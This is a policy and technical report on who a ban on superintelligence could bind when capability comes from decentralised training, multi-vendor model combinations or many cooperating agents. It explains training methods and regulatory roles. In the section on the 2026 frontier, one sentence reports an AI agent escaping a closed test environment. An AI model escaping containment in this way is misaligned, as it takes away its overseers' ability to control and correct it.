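# Superhuman AI capability with no single responsible developer: whom a ban could bind and who could be held liable

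## What a ban on superintelligence assumes about who builds it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition, has more than 71,000 signatures, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to ban it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Such proposals usually assume that one company builds one system, so a regulator can direct its order to that company and a court can make it pay for harm. Superhuman capability might also arise in other ways: many computer owners could train a model together, a firm could combine other companies' models into a system stronger than any of them, or thousands of people could separately run agents that work with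 one another. In those cases, it is much less clear who the builder is and whether any one party could stop the system.

### How developers make and run a model

A *model* is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers it uses to compute that output. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States.

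Software sets a model's weights automatically in a process called *training*. It gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of data. The first and usually longest stage, pre-training, gives the model general patterns of language and knowledge. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks or rewards it for good answers. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and running it doesn't change the weights.

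*Compute* is the amount of calculation that all this uses. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. European law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second. Running constantly at full speed, one H100 would take some 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would take about 12 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give (roughly $500,000 for 16), the ten thousand chips alone would cost around $300 million.

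Running a finished model can take far less. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model with 27 billion weights. This matters because anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access over the internet, so it can refuse a customer or withdraw the service.

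An *agent* is a model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, writing a program and testing it. The software around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, holds the agent's standing instructions, permissions and guardrails. Hu and Rong think the harness is what mainly determines how an agent behaves in use. Thousands of agents can run on the same weights and behave quite differently, and changing a harness takes hours, while training a model takes weeks or months. An *orchestrator* is software one level up that splits a task, sends the parts to several models or agents and combines the results.

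### What counts as superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most capable people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition allowed any hardware, including "an ensemble of networked computers", but excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom held that, although these groups can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do badly at much that a person finds easy, such as holding a conversation in real time.

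Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* left more room for groups by distinguishing three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more members or better organisation. The guide adds that the collective kind needs tasks that can be split into parallel pieces and loses effort to communication, and that the nearest existing examples (firms, governments, academic fields) move slowly compared with the people in them.

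Definitions written with law in mind vary mostly in how high they set the bar:

- The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, writes of AI agents, in the plural, that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities.
- The Future of Life Institute asks for more: AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.
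- Sanders and Casar ask for less. Their bill would cover a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- Scher and colleagues use a test of consequences, namely whether an AI is superhuman enough to plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce such a thing, their draft treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as if superintelligence were the aim.

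For a system with many contributors, where a definition sets its threshold may matter less than what it applies the threshold to. "An intellect" or "a system" suggests one bounded thing, and it is debatable whether 50,000 cooperating agents are one thing. A test based on consequences avoids part of that debate, because a group can cause a catastrophe whether or not it counts as a mind. But even the draft treaty applies its test to "any AI", which it defines as a computational system, so someone would still have to decide what counts as part of the system.

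### The roles that rules distinguish

AI rules classify people by what they do with a model, and the European Union's AI Act has the most developed vocabulary for this. The European Commission's *Article 3* lists the Act's definitions as they read in May 2026. It defines a *provider* as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Other laws usually say *developer*. A *downstream provider* integrates a model, its own or another company's, into an AI system. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use one for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under this definition and are ordinarily called users.

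The Act also uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. For agents, it is more useful to define the operator narrowly, as the person or firm that runs a copy of an agent and can switch that copy off.

A *modifier*, who takes a finished model and trains it further, falls between provider and deployer. Under its guidelines, the European Commission regards a modifier as a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute would take one H100 over a century, so nearly everyone who adapts a model stays below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

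Most of the scheme depends on the first role, the provider, which knows how the model was made, documents it, and gives everyone further down the chain what they need to comply. A 2025 US Senate bill has the same structure. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, no person may deploy an advanced AI system unless "the developer" has complied with a federal evaluation programme. The definite article presupposes that there is one. Hu and Rong find that every major framework they consider, from the AI Act to the AI company Anthropic's own safety policy, likewise assumes an identifiable entity that somebody can sanction, correct or compel.

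European law does provide for joint development. According to the law firm Freshfields' reading of the Commission's guidelines, when several parties develop a model for a consortium, the provider is typically the coordinator and in some cases the consortium itself. This approach requires a coordinator, or a consortium organized enough to receive an order, so it helps less when the developers are a loose group of strangers.

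Hu and Rong distinguish two ways the usual approach can fail. In an *accountability gap*, the rule has no identifiable addressee, meaning a person or body that it is directed at and that a court could punish for breaking it. In an *incapacitation gap*, the addressee exists and may be willing to obey, but cannot change or stop the running system. Better investigation might close an accountability gap, but it would not help with an incapacitation gap.

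### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases show where the one-company picture comes under strain.

In the *training case*, 1,000 computer owners jointly train one model that none of them could have afforded to train alone. Each contributes machines, and software passes the updates between them over the internet. This is decentralised training, which differs from the distributed training that large companies already do across several of their own sites. The developer's role still exists, but it is split among many people. Somebody wrote the software and somebody probably started the run, yet neither has to own any of the computers. Hu and Rong point to two small versions that already exist: INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that volunteers' machines helped to post-train, and Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that was pre-trained over the public internet by participants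 who did not need to trust one another.

The *combination case* requires no new training. A firm joins three vendors' models into a system that is superintelligent, although none of the models is on its own. An orchestrator might have the first model plan, the second carry out the plan and the third look for mistakes. A ban could easily name this firm, the *integrator*, so this case fits the usual assumption best of the three. It is less clear how a ban should treat the vendors, since each supplied a product that was lawful by itself and may not have known what the integrator was building.

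In the *population case*, 50,000 operators run agents on the same downloadable weights. An agent that is busy, or poor at a task, passes the task to another agent, possibly for payment. Only the agents' joint output might be superhuman. The developer published a model that was not superhuman on its own, and each operator only started a program. Any operator can switch off their own agents, but those of the other 49,999 keep running. Under Bostrom's 1998 definition, this population might not count as a superintelligence, just as a company does not, though it fits the collective form of superintelligence in his 2014 book fairly well.

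Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in August 2026 that the best safeguard for superintelligence is to "distribute it widely" and let every person direct it, according to Gizmodo.

### The frontier in late 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had announced a superintelligence. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought it could arrive as soon as 2027. AI has already done some things that no person had managed. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. But the definitions of superintelligence require such performance across most fields.

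The strongest models come from single companies. In *AI #197*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model on 3 December, though he still did most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5, from its rival Anthropic. He also credited American firms' closed models with a large lead. Cost explains much of this. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues rely on this need to make their treaty enforceable, though they concede that new development methods could weaken it. Hu and Rong think the barrier is already eroding.

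For now, a company can choose to delay or pause its own AI development. Landymore reported that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its makers intend). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In each case, one company's management made the decision and controlled the machines. The 1,000 owners in the training case would first have to agree to stop, or depend on someone who could halt the run for all of them.

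The newest proposal from industry makes the same assumption. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the leading AI companies to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they don't name a first threshold or anyone to check compliance. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a single model predicts text. The training case would yield a score like any other. The combination case has three models, and there is no obvious way to combine their scores. In the population case, the score would be the same whether one copy of the weights was running or 50,000.

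## Training one model on computers owned by many people

In the training case, 1,000 computer owners jointly train one model. Several start-ups have organised smaller runs of this kind over ordinary internet connections, some with a few dozen owners and one with more than a thousand consumer chips. The largest model produced this way has 72 billion weights and is far less capable than frontier models. Even so, these runs show how strangers can train a model together and which jobs a single party still does.

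### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training, in which a central entity coordinates the sites. One reason to use several sites is that it is easier to find one gigawatt of electricity in ten places than ten gigawatts in one. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a ten-gigawatt run could perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time. Although Epoch AI calls this training "decentralized", one company would control every site, so a ban could name that company like any other developer.

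*Decentralised training* uses computers contributed by a community. Kryś and colleagues also require that no central entity coordinates them. Taken literally, this would exclude every run they knew of, since they found that no protocol was yet fully decentralised. They still count the 2024 model INTELLECT-1 as an example. A more practical test is whether the computers belong to many independent owners. How much one party organises the training is a separate question.

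An open project isn't necessarily decentralised. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (September 2026) announced a run that anyone can follow live, with public code and training logs. Outsiders can comment, but they don't supply the machines. One foundation donated the compute.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to train on many chips is *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through a different part of the data. At each step, each group computes a *gradient*, a list of proposed changes with one number for every weight. The groups exchange and average their gradients before the next step, so all the copies stay identical.

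A gradient contains one number for each of the model's weights. For a model with 72.7 billion weights, at 16 bits per number, that is about 1.16 trillion bits, or 145 gigabytes. A data-centre link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send this in about 12 seconds, while a home or office connection that uploads 100 megabits a second needs 3.2 hours. A model of this size might take 180,000 steps to train, so uploading one gradient per step would alone take more than 60 years. For a model with 671 billion weights and links of 60 megabits a second, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the figure at 5,000 years.

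Long (2024) wrote in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay for the start-up Pluralis, that most experts still thought this made the idea infeasible. Long disagreed, and argued that the obstacle lay in methods designed for data centres. The later runs have confirmed that point.

### Sending less data, less often

Most of those runs build on DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It lets participants train alone for a while between exchanges. One round works as follows:

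1. All *n* participants start with the same shared weights, θₜ.
2. Participant *r* trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, and ends with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
3. It subtracts the new weights from the old ones and sends the difference: Δᵣ = θₜ − θᵣ.
4. Software averages the differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.
5. An *outer optimiser*, which is a rule for updating the shared model, applies the average. In its simplest form, the rule is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αΔ, where α sets how far the model moves. Everyone starts the next round from θₜ₊₁.

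Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three participants end the round with 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, and their average is 0.06. If α is 1, the shared weight becomes 0.44, which is the mean of the three results. With a smaller α, it moves only part of the way to that mean.

Douillard and colleagues found that participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of an ordinary run to get the same result, and the 1,000 owners in the training case would need nearly four times. Nobody has tested this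 at anything like that scale, so both figures are rough.

Later methods also shrink each message. One of them is SparseLoCo, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes, and which the start-up Covenant AI used to train Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the settings. The software divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, rounded to 2 bits apiece. It keeps whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so a small but persistent change gets through eventually. If eᵣ is this leftover and Sᵣ is the message that participant *r* sends, then:

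Sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − Sᵣ

Here Top-k selects the largest changes, Q rounds them, and β (0.95 in this run) slowly shrinks old leftovers. The participants then average the messages Sᵣ instead of the full differences.

Lidin and colleagues report that this compresses the traffic more than 146-fold, a figure that assumes the uncompressed weights are 32-bit numbers. Each of the 64 changes in a block takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. Compared with 16-bit numbers, the saving is 73-fold. At 896 bits per block, one participant's message for the whole model is about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) and takes around 160 seconds to upload at 100 Mbit/s. Dividing the 16-bit size by 146 would wrongly give 80 seconds, because it counts the step from 32 to 16 bits twice.

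Each participant must also download what the others sent. Lidin and colleagues report an average pause of 70 seconds per round, with 20 participants and speeds of at most 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. Their settings imply about 145 seconds for the upload and ten minutes for the downloads, which is hard to reconcile with the reported pause. The method would still be workable with the longer wait, because participants trained for 20 minutes in each round, so 12 minutes of waiting would leave their chips busy about 60% of the time.

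### What the runs have produced

Prime Intellect, another start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with DiLoCo, using 100 steps per round and 8-bit messages. The model has 10 billion weights, and its training run used up to 112 H100 chips in 14 *nodes* (machines or groups of machines that each join as one unit). The organisers had to approve contributors before they could take part. Epoch AI judges INTELLECT-1 about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took a similar amount of compute to train.

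Consilience 40B, a Nous Research model, was also trained only by approved contributors. Lidin and colleagues tested a version that had processed 1.2 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would score 25%. The project was still under way, so this result shows little about what the method could eventually achieve.

Among the large runs, Covenant-72B was the first that anyone could join without approval. It had processed about 1.1 trillion tokens when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. By a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the amount at which European law presumes that a model is among the most advanced. Its 6,190 rounds, at a little over 21 minutes each, would have taken roughly three months.

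The newest run, Teutonic-I, replaced averaging with a contest between versions of the model. From June to August 2026, contributors took the best version so far, trained it further with whatever data and machines they liked, and submitted the result as a challenger. An evaluator tested both versions on the same passages of text, and the challenger replaced the current version only if it predicted the passages better by a set margin. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* records 2,163 contests, of which challengers won 203. The method doesn't need frequent exchanges, but it pools compute less well than DiLoCo because work on losing challengers adds nothing to the model.

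The table compares these models with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2, which their developers trained in ordinary data centres. The compute figures are calculated with the six-operations rule.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could contribute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved participants | 24.2% |
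| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8×10^23 | Anyone with suitable chips | 67.1% |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Not stated | Anyone | 75.3% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 5.5×10^23 | One developer | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 8.4×10^23 | One developer | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B used less compute than the two data-centre models and did about as well, though its training data explain part of that. Before the last phase of pre-training, it scored 62.5%, below both. Covenant AI then switched from ordinary web text to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, and the score rose to 67.1%. Covenant-72B's chat version beat K2's on a test of harder mathematics (26.3% to 19.1%) but did much worse on school-level word problems (63.9% to 79.0%). Decentralised training at this scale doesn't seem to reduce performance much, but the comparison is with old models. LLaMA-2 dates from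 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was old-fashioned by 2026.

Teutonic-I's higher score is harder to interpret. Its contributors chose their own training data, and dendriteholdings does not name the competition's 12 datasets or document any check for benchmark questions in them. A model trained on some of the questions would score higher without being more capable.

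Post-training tolerates slow links better than pre-training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. More than 800 nodes generated attempts with copies of the model, while a separate set of machines updated the weights. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the updating. The nodes could use weights that were a few updates old, so they didn't have to wait for the newest ones. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, and they are unsure whether the cause was decentralisation or a wider problem with this kind of training. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

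### The distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. The compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in the middle of 2031.

The faster of those rates doesn't seem to have held in 2026. Epoch AI put the largest runs at between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP. Twenty times the top of that range would be about 10^25 FLOP, but Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues called the largest run yet, used less than 6×10^23. Teutonic-I is about an eighth of its size. If frontier runs grew fivefold over the year, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold than 1,000-fold. Marin, the open project with a single donor, plans a run of about 2.5×10^24 FLOP by the same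 rule of thumb, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

A new run could change this quickly, depending on how large it could get. Epoch AI thinks internet speeds won't limit the size of runs for some time. Methods that cut traffic eightfold would allow a model eight times larger. Training it would take about 64 times more compute, because a larger model also needs more data. Epoch AI assumes that several such methods will work together at scale, which developers have only partly tested.

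Finding enough computers looks harder. Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how much computing power a decentralised network could gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would yield 2×10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4's training. But Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the figure directly to model training, which is a very different workload. The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

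Epoch AI's comparison by cost is less optimistic than Long's 2024 comparison by power use, but more realistic. Bitcoin miners used 17 gigawatts on average, about a hundred times as much as the largest centrally controlled pools of AI chips at that time, and Long inferred that a decentralised network could outgrow any company. But mining machines can't train models, and AI chips cost far more per watt.

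From these precedents, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but are unlikely to reach the frontier before 2030. The upper end assumes that contributors would earn enough to invest on Bitcoin's scale. They would also need suitable hardware. Each Covenant-72B participant had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which excludes nearly everyone with a home computer. Clark estimates that about 160 chips were running at a time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

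### Who did what in the Covenant-72B run

Lidin and colleagues describe the run in enough detail to separate most of the roles.

| Role | Who did it | One party or many? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | Covenant AI, with researchers from the institute Mila | One group |
| Planning and starting the run | Covenant AI | One |
| Supplying computers | At least 70 participants over the run, about 17 in an average round | Many |
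| Supplying data | Covenant AI, which prepared public datasets and put them online | One |
| Carrying the updates | Cloudflare, through its commercial storage service | One |
| Checking contributions | A validator running Covenant AI's Gauntlet software | One |
| Paying contributors | Bittensor, a blockchain network, in its own tokens | One network |
| Holding the weights | Every participant during the run, and anyone after publication | Many |

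Covenant AI also adjusted the run while it was under way. It lengthened the schedule when fewer people took part than planned, and it lowered α from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late in training.

The validator was most important for allowing strangers to participate. A participant might send random numbers to collect payment without doing the work, or copy someone else's update. Gauntlet tested a sample of the updates to see whether each one improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data. An update that helped more with the other data earned a negative score, since its sender had probably not trained on the assigned data. About 24 participants submitted updates in an average round, and the validator accepted 17. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could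 dominate the average. These measures protect the run from cheats and saboteurs, but they don't give contributors a say in what the model learns.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a network can remain centralised. It is algorithmically centralised if all updates pass through one server for averaging, and operationally centralised if an organisation assigns the work and manages the machines. Covenant-72B was not algorithmically centralised, since each participant downloaded the accepted updates and averaged them itself, but it had considerable operational centralisation. A fully peer-to-peer run would have neither kind. Participants would verify one another's work with cryptographic proofs and reorganise themselves when a machine failed, so no single party could halt training.

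A month later, a dispute began over how decentralised Bittensor itself was. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects, which Unchained reported were the team's income. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the payments and had only sold tokens, as any holder can. He didn't answer Dare's claim that he also effectively controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

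These accounts don't settle who was right about the payments. TAO Daily, an outlet that covers Bittensor, reported that within four days after Covenant AI left, Steeves had rebuilt its former section of the network from scratch, with a new training method and the aim of reaching a trillion weights. Teutonic-I came from that rebuilt section. If the report is accurate, one person could replace the rules under which everyone else trained, whatever the network's formal powers were.

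### Models that no participant holds in full

In Covenant-72B, every participant had the whole model and could keep it. Pluralis instead splits the model among participants. A model consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, and Pluralis gives each participant a few consecutive layers. Someone with one consumer graphics card can therefore help train a model that wouldn't fit on it. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-weight model this way, and in a public run it trained a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer chips around the world.

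This design requires much more frequent communication, because every piece of text has to travel through all the layers, and the corrections have to travel back. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives an example with 32 layers. The output of one layer for a single passage is about 67 megabytes, which takes 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. One pass through the whole model would take almost 3 minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes. Pluralis therefore restricts the layers' outputs mathematically so that a much shorter list of numbers can represent them, which makes each message about 100 times smaller and cuts the sending time from 5 seconds to 0.05.

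The machines were also unreliable. Several participants held copies of the same layers and averaged their changes, as in ordinary data parallelism, but they often dropped out during the averaging. Some averaged with only a tenth of their peers, so the copies diverged. Pluralis let training continue and had the machines share a sample of their weights every five steps to bring the copies closer together again.

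Contributors to such a run can't use or publish the model on their own, because each has only a fragment. Pluralis, however, saves the layers at intervals so that it can restart or test the model, and together they make a complete copy. Anyone who placed a machine at every stage could also collect all the layers. Central roles also remain. An "authorizer" admits each machine, and separate programs that know the full layout direct the data from one group of layers to the next.

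*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes a way to remove the constant traffic between layers. Each participant trains one block of layers on its own small task. The block receives some text and a version of the correct answer blurred with random noise, and learns to recover the answer. Different blocks handle different amounts of noise. The finished model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in turn, each making the answer clearer. Participants working on the same block still average their updates, but they need nothing from the other blocks during training.

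In a small single-chip test of predicting text one character-sized unit at a time, the method reached an error score of 1.36, close to the score of about 1.32 from ordinary training. When three machines trained a model over the public internet, the score fell from 5.58 to 1.81, which shows that the model was learning, but its error remained well above the single-chip result. In simulations, quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived on time. Toth and Oprisa's design lets peers average the updates without a coordinator, but when they trained one shared model with six workers, they used a coordinator and ran all six on one eight-chip machine.

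## Combining models from different vendors into one system

The system in the combination case joins three vendors' models, and companies already sell less capable versions of it. One is Fugu, from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. Customers send requests to Fugu as they would to a single model, and Fugu passes the work to models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sakana AI reports that Fugu's strongest version beat all three on 7 of 11 tests, mostly by a few percentage points (*Sakana Fugu Technical Report*, 2026). Other researchers have found no gain from combining models, often because the models make the same mistakes.

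### Five methods

Engineers mainly combine models in five ways. None requires access to the models' weights, so an integrator can use closed models it only rents.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | One task, which a router sends to one model | That model's answer | The router often can't tell in advance which model will be right |
| Voting | The same question, sent to every model | The most common answer | The models share errors, or weak models outvote a strong one |
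| Revision | A question and other models' draft answers | A new answer from the revising model | The reviser copies a mistake or spoils a good draft |
| Search with a checker | A task and a program that scores attempts | The attempt with the best score | Many tasks have no reliable checker |
| Trained orchestrator | A task and a list of available models | The result of a plan that gives each model a subtask | The orchestrator splits the task badly or picks the wrong model for a step |

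### When a combination beats its parts

Voting helps when models make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the models all give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

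A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model alone when the models differ in quality. If errors are independent, a vote among one model with 90% accuracy and two with 70% is correct only 86.8% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the stronger one.

Dividing a task among models can bring a much larger gain. Suppose a task has three steps that must all succeed, and each of three models is 95% reliable at a different step and 40% reliable at the other two. Any one model alone succeeds about 15% of the time (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4). An orchestrator that gives each step to the best model for it succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95³).

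That result depends on the orchestrator assigning each step to the model that is best at it. If it picked a model at random for each step, the success rate would be about 20%. The gain also shrinks as the models become more alike. If each were 90% reliable outside its speciality, one model alone would succeed 77% of the time, and the combination would still succeed 86% of the time.

Another limit of routing and voting is that they can only return an answer that one of the models gave. Their accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6%, and all 67 failed on 5.2%, so a perfect router would have solved 94.8%.

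The question format also affects the ceiling. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. When Chen asked 79 such questions without the answer options, every model failed on the same ten.

A router could turn three models into a superintelligence because the definition of superintelligence requires breadth. If each model exceeded human performance in a different third of all fields, no single model would be superintelligent, but a system that sent each question to the right model would be. Some researchers call a general system assembled from narrower ones "patchwork AGI". However, the integrator needs a method that lets the models build on one another's work if the system is to solve problems that none of them can solve alone.

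### Shared mistakes

In practice, models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An integrator therefore can't ensure that models' errors are independent just by buying from several vendors.

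Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with a known right answer. The three were right 92% of the time on average. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it managed only 93.3%. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth is roughly:

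n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

On a second set of 300 pairs, the vote scored 68%, three points below the models' average individual score. Adding weaker models can make a group somewhat more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to a group of six frontier models, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8 on the first set. Its vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%, still less than the three strongest models achieved together.

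A vote among models can reject a correct answer that some of them gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A perfect router would recover those answers, but real routers fall far short. Chen tested four of them with 15 models on a mixture of mostly easy questions, where perfect routing would have gained 4.4 percentage points over the best model. The most successful router captured 9% of that gain, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and two others did worse than using the best model every time. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read a summary of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same model. Chen argues that routers struggle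 because a question's wording gives little indication of which model will be right when the best models disagree.

Combining models from different vendors can help even when their errors are correlated. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Yet *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to allocate five forecasts per question was to divide them among four models. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace. It ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but its predictions were less like the others'.

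### From Mixture-of-Agents to multi-model search

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success for the revision method. The system arranged open-weight models in layers, and each model read all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. It scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges answer quality, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni, a leading closed model at the time.

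Mixing different models may not have caused the improvement. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reports that combining repeated answers from one strong model often works better than mixing different models, especially when those models vary in quality. When Chen compared the two approaches using six models of similar accuracy, the mixture did better by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On a second test, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. Mixing models from different vendors seems to help a little if the models are about equally good.

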